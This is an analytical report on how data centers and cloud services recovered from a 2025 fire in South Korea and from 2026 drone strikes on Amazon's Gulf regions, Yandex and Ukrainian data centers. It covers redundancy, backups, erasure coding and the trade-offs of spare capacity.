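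| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share of 709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 11 | 15 | 238 | 33.6% |
| October 17 | 21 | 357 | 50.4% |
| October 24 | 28 | 481 | 67.8% |
| December 30 | 95 | 709 | 100% |

The table does not show that many undamaged systems also stayed down. If 96 of the 709 systems burned, 613 did not. The government had restored 357 systems after 21 days, so at least 256 undamaged ones were still down, although the air conditioning had been working again since September 28. One likely reason is that intact systems relied on destroyed ones, a kind of dependence that Banerjee and colleagues modeled for power and communication networks. A standby copy of every important system might therefore have shortened the wait for many undamaged ones.

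Officials graded systems by importance to decide what to restore first. After three weeks, they had restored 31 of the 40 systems in the top grade and 139 of the 340 in the lowest. These priorities cost nothing and clearly helped, but nine of the most important systems were still down.

The last three systems came back on December 29, on a cloud platform at NIRS's center in Daegu. Nobody had prepared this surviving site as a full spare, but engineers could still use it for a slow form of failover by moving systems there and reinstalling them.

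By late October five people were under criminal investigation for professional negligence, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). The government promised to improve duplicate systems and real-time backup, and to raise safety standards for public data centers, which critics had called weaker than those for private ones. For 2026, parliament approved 49 billion won for emergency recovery equipment and a move to private cloud services, plus 343.4 billion won for disaster recovery and for gradually moving out of the aging Daejeon center. The total is roughly $270 million, less than 1 percent of the estimated price of a one-gigawatt AI site.

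## Drone strikes on Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf

The fire in South Korea damaged only one site, so the government could restart its last systems in Daegu. On March 1 and 2, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The Stack described it as apparently the first military attack on a giant cloud company's data center. Amazon had built both cloud regions to survive the loss of one availability zone, but the UAE region lost two within 17 hours and Bahrain lost a second in April. In September, Amazon announced that some of its customers' data was permanently lost.

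### How three zones are meant to cover for each other

Each of the two regions had three availability zones. Christian (2026) notes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that customers have to arrange any backups outside the region themselves.

The effect of losing a zone depends on which services a customer rents. A virtual server and its attached disk run in one zone and stop when that zone does, so a customer who wants to keep running has to pay for a second server in another zone. Amazon spreads some other services across the zones itself. Its cloud business, AWS, designed the file storage service S3 to keep every file intact and available even if one zone is completely lost.

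Many databases work on a similar principle. They keep a copy of the data in each of three zones and accept a change only if a majority of the copies confirm it. If one zone fails, the other two copies still form a majority and work continues. If two fail, the database stops accepting changes even though the last copy is undamaged, because the other two might still be running, cut off from it, and recording different changes.

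### From the first strike to the September statement

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. According to AWS's public log, "objects" struck a data center in zone 2 of the UAE region at about 16:30 local time on March 1 and started a fire. As in Strasbourg, firefighters had the power shut off, including the generators. Amazon first described the incident as a localized power issue and advised customers to use the other two zones.

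Zone 3 failed the next morning. Amazon posted its first notice about Bahrain, where one zone had also lost power, within three minutes of its notice about zone 3. Nearly 36 hours after its first report, Amazon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities and that a drone had struck near one of its Bahrain facilities. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

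| Date in 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Zone 2 loses power after a strike | Working normally |
| March 2 | Zone 3 loses power; customers cannot start new servers anywhere in the region | One zone loses power |
| Late March | Zones 2 and 3 still impaired | New disruption after drone activity |
| April | Amazon warns that the region cannot reliably run customers' applications | A second zone fails and the whole region stops |
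| September 15 | Amazon gives up on data held only in zone 2 and continues work on zones 1 and 3 | Amazon gives up on data held only in this region |

404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* counted around 60 affected services early on. AWS's log now lists about 140 for the UAE, and in mid-November all but five of them still had AWS's most serious status. Three large Emirati banks had outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Christian adds that Careem, a taxi and food delivery app with millions of users, also went down.

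Reports of the later damage are patchier. At the start of April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, but said in its September statement that the second Bahrain zone failed in April. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and the region had already been offline for months.

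Oracle, another American cloud company, suffered slight damage in early April when debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of its building in Dubai Internet City. The Dubai authorities called it a minor incident with no injuries and did not mention a data center, according to Business Standard's *Debris from aerial interception hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City* (2026). The case shows a limit of active defense, since debris from an intercepted weapon can still damage buildings.

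### One zone, two facilities or a whole region

On April 30, Amazon told customers in the UAE and Bahrain that recovery would take several months, and it suspended billing there. Its next public updates were two notices on September 15. The UAE notice covered resources and data hosted only in zone 2, and the Bahrain notice covered those hosted only in the Bahrain region. Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time.

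A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations counted two facilities with unrecoverable data. That count works if Bahrain is a single facility, but it understates the loss because Bahrain had three zones. Even a careful customer who paid for copies in all three could have lost everything. The two facilities are also not the two that drones hit directly in the UAE, because Amazon has not given up on one of those, zone 3.

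Amazon promised its next Bahrain update for early 2027 and one on the UAE "in the coming months", but had added nothing to the public log by mid-November. It is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. The log doesn't include repair costs or the number of customers who lost data. In March, Amazon described zone 1 as working normally, but the September notice lists it among the affected zones without explaining what happened.

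### Why the surviving zones could not take over

Amazon designed its cloud regions on the assumption that zones would fail separately, but in the Gulf one enemy was attacking all of them. Both regions suffered a correlated loss, a kind of failure that Baran's argument for spare parts left out.

Christian describes the loss of the two UAE zones as simultaneous, but the log shows that they failed about 17 hours apart. The multi-zone design worked during that gap. S3 operated normally without zone 2, and Amazon reported that customers already running applications across several zones were unaffected. But anyone who followed Amazon's early advice and started replacement servers in zone 3 would have lost those too the next morning.

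Moving was also harder than it should have been because the zones shared the software that controls the region. While only zone 2 was down, customers in the healthy zones got errors when they tried to set up network connections. Some needed to move a dead server's internet address to a working server so that users would reach the replacement. Amazon made that possible about 13 hours after its first notice, roughly four hours before zone 3 failed.

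The failures then spread through dependencies to services whose own machines may have been undamaged. The website and command-line tools that customers use to manage their servers broke down. Several other services, including one that runs customers' programs on demand, could not recover until S3 and the database service DynamoDB did.

Amazon therefore repaired the software first. By March 3, customers could store new files in S3 and read them back, but reading all of the older files still required repairs to the buildings.

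The surviving zones were also short of capacity. About four hours after the first notice, with two zones still working, so many customers were moving at once that Amazon warned of delays and advised them to try other server types. When zone 3 failed, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region. On March 3 Amazon was still holding back launches until it had enough capacity to support them safely.

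Amazon would not have kept enough machines free because of the expense. If three equal zones must carry the full load after one fails, a third of each has to stand idle, so the owner buys 50 percent more equipment than the work needs. If one zone must carry the full load after the other two fail, two thirds of each has to stand idle, and the owner buys three times what the work needs. Few customers would pay for that much spare equipment in peacetime.

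### Customers who left the region

On March 1, Amazon mostly pointed customers to the other zones. The next day it told UAE customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". By September, Amazon reported that most UAE customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy out, and that most Bahrain customers had left before the second zone failed. It did not give figures for either group.

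On March 2, the database company MongoDB, which runs customers' databases on Amazon's machines, said in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that databases with copies in several regions might see little or no impact, while those held only in the UAE might be fully unavailable. It suggested adding copies in another region to give an affected database a majority of working copies again. On March 26, MongoDB reported that customers could no longer modify their Bahrain databases. By April 1, they could not run them, move them or restore them from backups there.

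Customers in the Bahrain region had a little over three weeks after the first damage to leave it. In June, MongoDB still had no recovery option for data that existed only in Bahrain. In September, it marked the incident as resolved to tidy its status page, but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing.

Kong sells software that businesses use to manage traffic between their programs. Its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records the company's outage almost hour by hour. Errors began in the UAE on March 1. On March 2, Kong's engineers started moving everything to Bahrain, which had already lost a zone, and expected to finish in a few hours. Two hours later, they found that critical Amazon services were not responding there either.

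Kong got most of the lost system working again by the morning of March 3, less than two days after the first errors. In the meantime, Kong set up a read-only version so that customers could download their existing settings. The programs that carry customers' traffic kept running throughout, because the lost system only manages them.

Two days after the move, Kong found that some addresses still pointed to the failed region. Then the Bahrain region failed as well. On April 2, one month after the move, Kong declared an indefinite outage and sent customers to its systems in the European Union, India, Australia or the United States.

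A rehearsal might have caught the forgotten addresses and revealed how much the plan depended on Amazon's services in Bahrain. Neither Kong nor MongoDB mentions having rehearsed such a move, so their logs can't be used to judge how much practice helps. The logs do illustrate the value of keeping copies outside the region and of having a service that can run in a reduced form.

Government agencies, banks and hospitals in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian argues that the law therefore kept them from moving their data abroad, the only step that would have restored service, and they had to wait while the local sites were down. The UAE later let some organizations move data abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Permission in advance would have helped more, because customers whose only copy was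 in zone 2 had no data left to move.

### Did redundancy fail, or was it too close together?

The strikes can be read as evidence against redundancy. Amazon has about as much experience with it as any company in the world, and its customers had paid for spare zones, yet both regions failed. Spare capacity ran out within hours, and Kong's second region failed after its first. If an attacker can keep hitting sites until no copies are left, money spent on copies seems wasted, and stronger buildings start to look better.

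But all of those failures happened within reach of the same enemy. With a single zone down, the design worked as Amazon had promised. According to Amazon, only what existed nowhere else was permanently lost. Customers who left found working servers in other regions, so the redundancy outside the war held up. The second reading, that the copies were too close together, fits this record much better.

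Bahrain and the UAE are separate countries with separate power grids, so they are far enough apart to protect against a fire or a blackout, but they were too close together to protect against a war. Switching to another company's data centers nearby wouldn't solve the problem either. Microsoft, Google and Oracle all have sites in the region, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Iran's security chief warned in October that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Christian suggests running the main site on Amazon's cloud in the Middle East and keeping an emergency copy on a competitor's cloud in Europe.

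Spreading work across more regions also reduces the share of capacity that must stand idle. Covering the loss of one site takes a third of each with three equal zones, but only a thirtieth of each with thirty equal regions. A cloud company with many regions can therefore absorb the loss of a modest one with little spare capacity, as long as the work can run anywhere and the law lets it move. An AI company with four or five giant sites is much closer to the three-zone case.

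The strikes are weak evidence about hardening, because Amazon has published no comparison of protected and unprotected buildings under the same attack. They do show that rebuilding in the same place restores capacity but leaves it as exposed as before. The Emirati government seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

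### How much AI capacity was lost

Nobody outside Amazon knows how many accelerators the strikes destroyed or cut off. AWS's list of disrupted services in both countries includes Bedrock, which lets customers use ready-made AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train their own. The list establishes that AI work stopped there, but it doesn't show how many chips were affected or whether those in the damaged halls burned, got wet or only lost power.

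The total was probably small by industry standards. Hindustan Times describes the sites as cloud facilities, far smaller than AI data centers. Before the strikes on Yandex seven months later, by contrast, the company had published which supercomputers it ran and which chips they used.

Any customer who customized a model in Bahrain and stored the result only there has lost the weights along with everything else, and must repeat the work. Amazon has not said whether this happened to anyone.

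## The loss of three Yandex data centers

Between October 8 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the five data centers of Yandex, a Russian internet company. Yandex runs a search engine with about 70 percent of the Russian market, along with email, taxi, food delivery, payment and cloud services, and it trains its own AI models. Its three supercomputers were at two of the sites hit. After the first strike, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

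### Three strikes in four days

The strikes came a day or two apart, so Yandex could not repair one site before it lost the next. The capacities below come from Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026).

| Date in October 2026 | Site | Capacity | Result | Supercomputers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 | Sasovo | About 12 MW | Stopped completely | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| 9 | Kaluga | 63 MW | Several modules out of service | None |
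| Night of 10–11 | Vladimir | About 40 MW | Stopped completely | Galushkin |

UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* dates the Vladimir strike to the night of October 10, while most other outlets give October 11. Kommersant places the attack overnight between the two dates, and Yandex announced the shutdown on Sunday the 11th, so both dates refer to the same night. UA.News also reverses the order of the first two strikes, whereas Yandex reported losing Sasovo first.

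The three sites together had a capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly 6 percent of the total for all Russian data centers and a ninth of that of the Amazon site in New Carlisle. The capacity lost was smaller because part of the Kaluga site survived. Yandex reported no injuries.

The strikes disrupted more than 80 of Yandex's cloud services, including the interface through which other companies use its YandexGPT models, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). The Insider (2026) found disruption in at least six countries, and two Russian government systems, which track animal health and pesticides, went into emergency mode. The pizza chain Dodo couldn't take orders. Some outages that week were caused not by drones but by an October 8 fault at Curator, a security company that shields websites from floods of malicious traffic, which knocked out some of its customers,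 according to CNews' *Украинскими БПЛА атакован второй дата-центр «Яндекса»* (2026).

### Planning for the loss of one center

Before it lost three data centers, Yandex switched one off several times a month to check that the others could carry its services at peak load. Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы с сетевой доступностью 5 февраля 2020 года* (2020) describes the practice and a drill that went wrong. Engineers moved the load away from the chosen site, but within minutes the internal directory that programs use to find each other slowed down at the remaining sites. Traffic was heavier than in earlier drills, and one large internal user had mistakenly kept up its requests. Customers had trouble reaching the cloud for two and a half hours that afternoon. The drill exposed a weakness shared by the data centers while all of them were still intact, and Yandex promised to enlarge the directory and divide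 it into separate parts.

In 2025, a power failure took out one of the cloud's three availability zones, and Yandex used the same plan, moving work to its other data centers. Customers who ran their applications only in the lost zone stayed offline until it recovered, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*.

In both cases Yandex lost one center while the others worked normally. A source who knew its systems told The Bell, a Russian news site, that Yandex could tolerate losing one center, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services, UA.News reports. Oleg Izumrudov, the head of a consortium of Russian storage developers, was more confident. On October 9, with two sites already hit, he said that data centers could lose 80 percent of their equipment without losing data,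 and that he expected all digital services to stay available, if slower, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» разводит «облака»* (2026). His prediction was nearly right about the data but much too optimistic about the services.

Keeping every service at full strength through such a loss would have been expensive. By the same arithmetic as for Amazon's zones, a company with five equal sites has to buy two and a half times the capacity its work needs to survive the loss of any three.

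Yandex had also valued speed when it chose where to build. In *Infrastructure updates*, Yandex Cloud's chief technology officer, Ivan Puzyrevskiy, announced a new zone near the existing Vladimir site, close enough for data to travel between them in under a millisecond. A bank can then record a payment in both places before confirming it, without making the customer wait. The new zone opened in March 2026 with its own power supply and communications. The Insider's *Третий дата-центр «Яндекса» подвергся воздушной атаке. В нем размещался суперкомпьютер «Галушкин»* (2026) found no reports of damage there after the strike. But both sites, like Amazon's Gulf zones, were within reach of the same enemy.

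Yandex had some reserve capacity beyond its own five data centers. On October 14, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the company had quickly moved key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance and that his ministry had helped it find more, according to Interfax's *В Минцифры заявили, что помогли "Яндексу" после атаки на ЦОДы*. The reserves were too small for all its customers. On October 11, with two zones down, Yandex stopped granting cloud customers extra capacity and advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, according to ServerNews' *«Яндекс» предупредила о полной остановке работы ЦОД во Владимире из-за атаки БПЛА*.

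Yandex also arranged for three rivals, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to take in its customers faster. Nine days after that plan became public, drones hit a VK data center.

### Rebuilding files from pieces

Most of the stored data survived. Yandex Disk, which holds users' photos and documents, kept copies of each file at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was reachable. Engineers spent several weeks reassembling racks of drives and then restoring some damaged files from fragments, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), a summary of a company broadcast on December 2. By November 30, users could reach 99.99 percent of the data again, and Yandex had not confirmed any case of a file losing every copy.

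A storage system can rebuild a file even if no site holds all of it. Suppose the system splits a file into two halves and treats them as the numbers 3 and 5. It draws a straight line with a height of 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2. At positions 3, 4 and 5, the line has heights of 7, 9 and 11. Five sites each store a different one of these five heights.

Any two points determine a straight line, so any two sites can restore the file. If only the sites with 7 and 11 survive, the system can calculate that the line rises by 4 over two positions, or 2 per position. Counting back from 7 gives 5 and then 3, the original halves. Real systems use more complex curves and many more pieces, a technique called erasure coding.

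The five half-sized pieces take up 2.5 times the space of the file, and the file survives the loss of any three sites. Full copies would need four sites and four times the space to survive the same loss. The factor of 2.5 is the same as for computing capacity, but the extra storage requires hard drives instead of accelerators.

Copies and pieces help only if they fail separately, as Yandex had learned on a small scale in June 2020. Its cloud kept each block of data on several servers in different racks and could lose two servers from a group without losing data. Three servers in one group failed within an hour and a half, before the system had finished making new copies, and some customers lost data. Yandex Cloud's *Проблемы при работе с дисками 19 июня 2020 года* (2020) also reports that managed databases spread over several zones lost nothing, though they could not record changes for a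 few minutes.

Cloud customers fared worse in 2026 than users of Yandex Disk because many had to arrange their own copies. On November 10, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16 percent of customers' data. The other 2.84 percent could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had made no backups on the platform, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 97% клиентских данных в Yandex Cloud*. Customers who had used the cloud's backup tools lost no data.

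These figures come from the company that sells the backup tools, and they are incomplete. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) treats them as shares of the data affected by the strikes, although Interfax's wording could also mean shares of all the data in the cloud. Yandex has not disclosed how many of the roughly 64,000 customers lost data. Still, backups cost little and apparently made the difference between full recovery and permanent loss, much as they had in Strasbourg.

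Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual servers, though customers can opt out. It also waived cloud charges for the rest of October, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен*. After the second strike, it added a clause to its user agreements freeing it from liability for drone attacks. Yandex now advises customers to store at least one copy of their data separately.

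### Payments first, taxi orders by telephone

On October 12, users of Yandex Pay still couldn't transfer or withdraw money, and taxi drivers and couriers couldn't cash out their earnings, according to The Insider. Yandex's engineers made access to money, transfers and payments their top priority. They left loans for later, along with transaction histories, which customers don't need in order to buy groceries. South Korean officials had similarly ranked whole government systems, but Yandex also ranked functions within a single service.

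Without its app, the taxi business had drivers accept orders by telephone and sent them the address in a text message. Alexander Anikin, who runs the service, said in the December broadcast that his team had since drawn up three plans for different levels of available computing. In the most restricted plan, the priority is to find a driver and pass on the order. This needs very little computing, but someone has to decide beforehand which functions the business can do without.

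Yandex Cloud opened a new availability zone at a separate location in 13 days. Konstantin Kramlikh, who heads the cloud's infrastructure development, said such work usually takes months. By the end of October, Yandex had restored the key functions of its services, though some features were still missing. This took weeks, while the South Korean government needed 95 days after a fire at one site. The comparison suggests that Yandex was better prepared, but the two organizations also differ greatly in staff, money and the age of their systems.

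### Three supercomputers without a copy

Yandex could not restore its supercomputers from fragments elsewhere. Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, all built with NVIDIA's A100 accelerators, had a combined speed of 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 million billion calculations per second. In November 2021 they ranked 19th, 36th and 40th on the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). By June 2026 they had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st. They were also small compared with current AI sites, as two of them shared a data center with little more than a hundredth of New Carlisle's capacity.

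Early reports suggested that the supercomputers were lost. The news site T-Invariant said all three had stopped indefinitely, and UA.News repeated its account in *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which predicted a delay of years. In late October, Yandex commented for the first time, saying that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already removed them from the sites that were hit and was setting them up at new ones. It gave no date for restarting them.

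Yandex had much better access to the machines than outsiders did, but it also had an interest in reassuring customers and investors. If its account is right, the strikes took Russia's best-known AI supercomputers out of use without destroying them. Yandex certainly lost weeks of computing. The three machines could work independently, so losing one would not necessarily have stopped the others, but the drones hit both sites that housed them.

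The strikes disrupted Yandex's model training more than its AI service. On October 11, the day after the last supercomputer's site went down, ServerNews reported that the cloud's AI service was partly available, so Yandex must have had some model weights, and accelerators to run them, at working sites. It also had a partial fallback for training. In September, Valery Stromov, the head of its Alice voice assistant business, had described a system that lends servers to training at night, when users send far fewer requests. After the strikes, however, Yandex probably had few idle servers to lend.

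Moving the old machines was probably the fastest way to regain capacity. A source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and sanctions make new accelerators even harder for a Russian company to get. Hardening can therefore succeed even if the building never works again, as long as it protects the chips until the owner can remove them.

### One lost center at VK and one at Sberbank

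On October 14, a drone hit a data center in Balakovo owned by the Russian bank Sberbank. The bank said it was operating normally. Four days later, drones hit one of the four data centers of VK, which owns Russia's main social network and the messaging app Max. VK said its services were available as usual.

The outage tracker Downdetector logged about 6,600 user complaints in 24 hours, and the monitoring group NetBlocks recorded a drop in VK's network availability to 56 percent, according to Mediasat's *Украинские беспилотники атаковали дата-центр VK в Ленинградской области. Что известно?* (2026). The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point claimed serious damage, which VK has not confirmed. VK's services stayed up in the sense that most people could use them most of the time, but the company did not disclose what the site contained or whether it had to move any work.

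VK and Sberbank may not have been better prepared than Yandex. When Yandex had lost only Sasovo, it looked much like VK. Its email worked intermittently for a few hours on the morning of October 8 and then recovered, CNews reported. The long outages came after Yandex lost more sites. VK and Sberbank each lost only one center, which Yandex had also rehearsed for, and nobody knows how either would have coped with losing three.

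### Russia orders both protection and spare capacity

Before the drones reached Yandex, the Russian government had started pressing companies to protect themselves. President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604 on August 24, 2026, after a summer of strikes on oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. It lets the state take temporary control of a company's property if the company fails to protect an important facility, protects it ineffectively, or takes too long to repair it. According to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026), the decree covers communications facilities and sets no time limit. The state's property agency can run the business but cannot sell it.

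Chris Weafer, a consultant on the Russian economy, saw the decree as an effort to make companies spend their own money on security, according to NDTV's *Russia Can Now Seize Companies That Fail To Stop Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). The political analyst Abbas Gallyamov said that after several hits on the same refinery, its owners have little reason to pay for repairs that the next drone may undo. The threat of seizure gives them a reason to pay, but it also makes owning such a site riskier.

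After the October strikes, the digital ministry's new emergency staff circulated protection requirements for all data centers, including those already running. The requirements combine hardening, active defense and backups for critical services, according to CNews' *Власти выдали ЦОДам требования по защите от атак БПЛА* (2026). They sort critical data centers into three categories by how much harm their loss would do. The ministry prefers bunkers and other underground buildings for the highest category, where a loss could interrupt key state functions for an hour or more, according to *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026). Ordinary buildings are acceptable for corporate data centers in the lowest category. Industry experts expected the work to take six months to a year and to raise prices by 5 to 10 percent.

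The investor Roman Chustuzian argued in Sia.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов* (2026) that protection adding 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost was negligible compared with losing 87 percent of its value. Whether the protection is worth buying depends on how likely an attack is and how well the protection works. Leaving aside the cost of downtime, a measure that adds 10 percent to the site's cost pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of such a loss by more than about 11 percentage points over the life of the site. A reduction that large is plausible for a data center within reach of an active drone campaign, but not for most others.

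Russian industry had been buying protection against drones for years. Suppliers estimated that 60 to 80 percent of civilian industrial companies had anti-drone equipment by April 2025, up from 25 to 30 percent at the end of 2023, according to Kommersant's *Предприятия закрываются от дронов* (2025). The suppliers put the year's spending at 30 to 90 billion rubles. Customers were also complaining more about how well the equipment worked. After the Yandex strikes, other data center operators began buying protection.

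On November 2, Putin also ordered data center owners, in Decree No. 802, to reserve 10 percent of their space and computing power within ten days. They may keep using the reserve, but if a government commission needs it for other services, they must hand it over within a day at a price the commission caps. One estimate in Vedomosti's *Владельцев ЦОДов обязали за 10 дней зарезервировать 10% мощностей* (2026) puts a tenth of Russia's commercial capacity at 90 to 100 megawatts, close to the combined size of the three Yandex sites. Another estimate is half as large. Commercial data centers were already mostly full, and setting up servers and connections usually takes days or weeks.

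An operator without free space will have to disconnect paying customers, and the ministry has advised companies to decide in advance which ones matter least. Refusing to hold a reserve could lead to a takeover under the August decree, according to CNews' *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (2026). A law meant to push companies to protect their buildings has become a way to enforce backup capacity. In a full data center, the order determines who loses service in an emergency but adds no machines, so it is closer to an operating procedure than to redundancy. It would create redundancy if operators built more capacity to replace the reserved space, but projects take seven or eight years to pay back, and CNews warned that some might be postponed.

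Yandex is spreading its cloud over new, independent sites in several Russian regions and plans to add more. Whether this adds redundancy or only disperses its equipment depends on how much spare equipment it buys. TechRadar reports growing interest among some Russian companies in data centers in Kazakhstan, although Russian law restricts where companies may keep citizens' personal data.

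## Ukraine's move of its data abroad

Ukraine started moving its most important records abroad more than four years before Yandex lost customers' data that had no second copy. In February 2022 Ukraine's parliament allowed public bodies to keep data in other countries, and by the end of that year ministries, universities and the country's largest bank had copied petabytes (thousands of terabytes) to Amazon's cloud. Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centers systematically in September 2026, when many private operators still had no backup sites.

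### A law passed a week before the invasion

Ukrainian law had required most government data, and some private data, to stay on servers inside Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). This kept the records under the state's control but left every lawful copy within range of Russian missiles. A week before the invasion, parliament passed emergency legislation that let data leave the country for the first time, FutureScot reports. Delo.ua's *Під землею, у хмарі та за кордоном* (2026) dates the permission to move state registers abroad to after the invasion began, so the earlier law may have needed a follow-up.

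The timing mattered because copying data takes weeks, so permission granted only after the first strikes, as in the UAE, can come too late.

### Suitcases and network links

On February 24, 2022, the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials at the country's embassy in London. They listed the government records that Amazon could help back up, including the population register, tax payments and education records, according to The Stack. Amazon then sent three Snowballs, rugged storage devices about the size of a suitcase, from Dublin. They reached Kraków in Poland two days after the meeting, by Amazon's account, and Ukrainian officials helped get them over the border.

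Shipping data on storage devices can be faster than sending it over a network. One such device has up to 80 terabytes of usable space, according to Tom's Hardware. A ten-gigabit link running without interruption would take about 18 hours to transfer that much, and about three months to transfer ten petabytes. Three devices hold at most 240 terabytes, around 2 percent of the ten petabytes that had left Ukraine by December 2022, so most of the data must have gone on further devices and trips, or over network links.

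The records Ukraine moved abroad ranged from birth certificates to land registries, according to The Irish Times (2022). By then Amazon counted 61 government migrations and was hosting data from 27 ministries and 18 universities. Infobae (2026) later reported a total of more than 15 petabytes from over 60 government bodies. That count covers only Amazon, and it is loose because it includes DTEK, a private energy company.

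### What a ministry or a bank had to change

George Dubinski, then a deputy minister of digital transformation, described the work in Ziare.com's *Ucraina a început să mute baze de date sensibile în afara granițelor* (2022). By June 2022, Ukraine had moved about 150 registers, or backups of them, abroad or was in talks to do so. Much of the government's information was in data centers inside Ukraine, and officials had to move it into a cloud system before they could send copies anywhere. They started with the databases that the economy depended on. Some registers held about 1.5 petabytes, and officials sometimes spent weeks designing, testing and adjusting a storage system.

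Ukraine's ministries also needed new encryption requirements, and they had to decide whether to trust the telecom networks that would keep the foreign copy up to date. They had to agree with the host country on whose security team would respond if hackers attacked the server. Poland hosted a private cloud that held only Ukrainian data, and officials from both countries tested it together.

A register copied to Poland is only a backup. To work from abroad, an institution also has to move its login system, its connections to other institutions and the programs that use the data, and then send its users to the new address. Tom's Hardware reports that PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, went beyond a backup by moving 270 applications to Amazon, along with four petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers in Ukraine.

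Dubinski said that missiles damaged a government data center in the first days of the war, but that Ukraine lost no data because it had backups. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, later said that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud," according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). The Iranian strikes on Amazon have since shown that this is not true of clouds in general, but Ukraine's copies were safe because they were in countries that Russia was not bombing.

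Some companies lost interest in foreign copies as the war went on. In Forbes Ukraine's sponsored article *Цифрова фортеця* (2024), the commercial director of Parkovyi, a data center in Kyiv, said that Ukrainian firms had begun to watch their spending again because hosting abroad cost 15 to 20 percent more. Parkovyi sold the cheaper alternative, so it had a reason to stress the price.

### The strikes of September 2026

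Kyiv had about 27 of Ukraine's 43 commercial data centers, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), so a company could buy space in several buildings and still have everything in one city under attack. Russia damaged or destroyed about ten data centers there in September, some more than once, according to InternetUA's *Хмарні мішені* (2026). Russia's Defense Ministry said the sites carried military traffic. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the claim (*Russia's latest target*), and Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian infrastructure. One drone strike on a data center in central Kyiv killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

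After the attack of September 23, about 100,000 households in and around the capital had internet problems, by the digital ministry's count.

| Operator | What Russia hit in 2026 | What kept working |
|---|---|---|
| Utels, internet provider | A data center with its core equipment, September 23 | Most customers were back in about two hours |
| Pavutyna, internet provider | Several sites, September 23 | Just over half of its network |
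| MiroHost, web hosting | Its data center in Ukraine, destroyed in the same wave | The 90 to 95 percent of customers hosted abroad |
| Datagroup, telecom operator | Its Kyiv data center, damaged September 25 and destroyed October 19 | Services from backup sites, by its own account |
| Cosmonova, hosting and networks | Its data center, September 25 and 26 | Client data in distant copies, but the site shut down |
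| Parkovyi, data center | Its only Kyiv site, September 23 and 29 | Client data at backup sites in the EU |
| Kyivstar, mobile operator | Several facilities during September | The mobile network, though its television platform faltered |

The figures for Utels and Pavutyna come from Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026). Most of the other entries also rest on the companies' own statements. Datagroup reported that all its services continued after the first strike, but *Нови руски удари смутиха интернет и TV мрежите в Киев*, from the Bulgarian daily Sega, describes serious disruption for many of Datagroup's customers.

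MiroHost provides the clearest evidence for keeping copies abroad, since it lost its whole Ukrainian site and up to 95 percent of its customers didn't notice. But a backup in Poland can't replace an internet provider's cables and routers, which have to be near the homes they serve. Kyivstar kept its mobile network running by using reserves and rerouting traffic inside Ukraine. Anatolii Frolenkov of 1-IX, an exchange where networks pass traffic to one another, said smaller providers could have done the same, but many could not afford the duplicate equipment.

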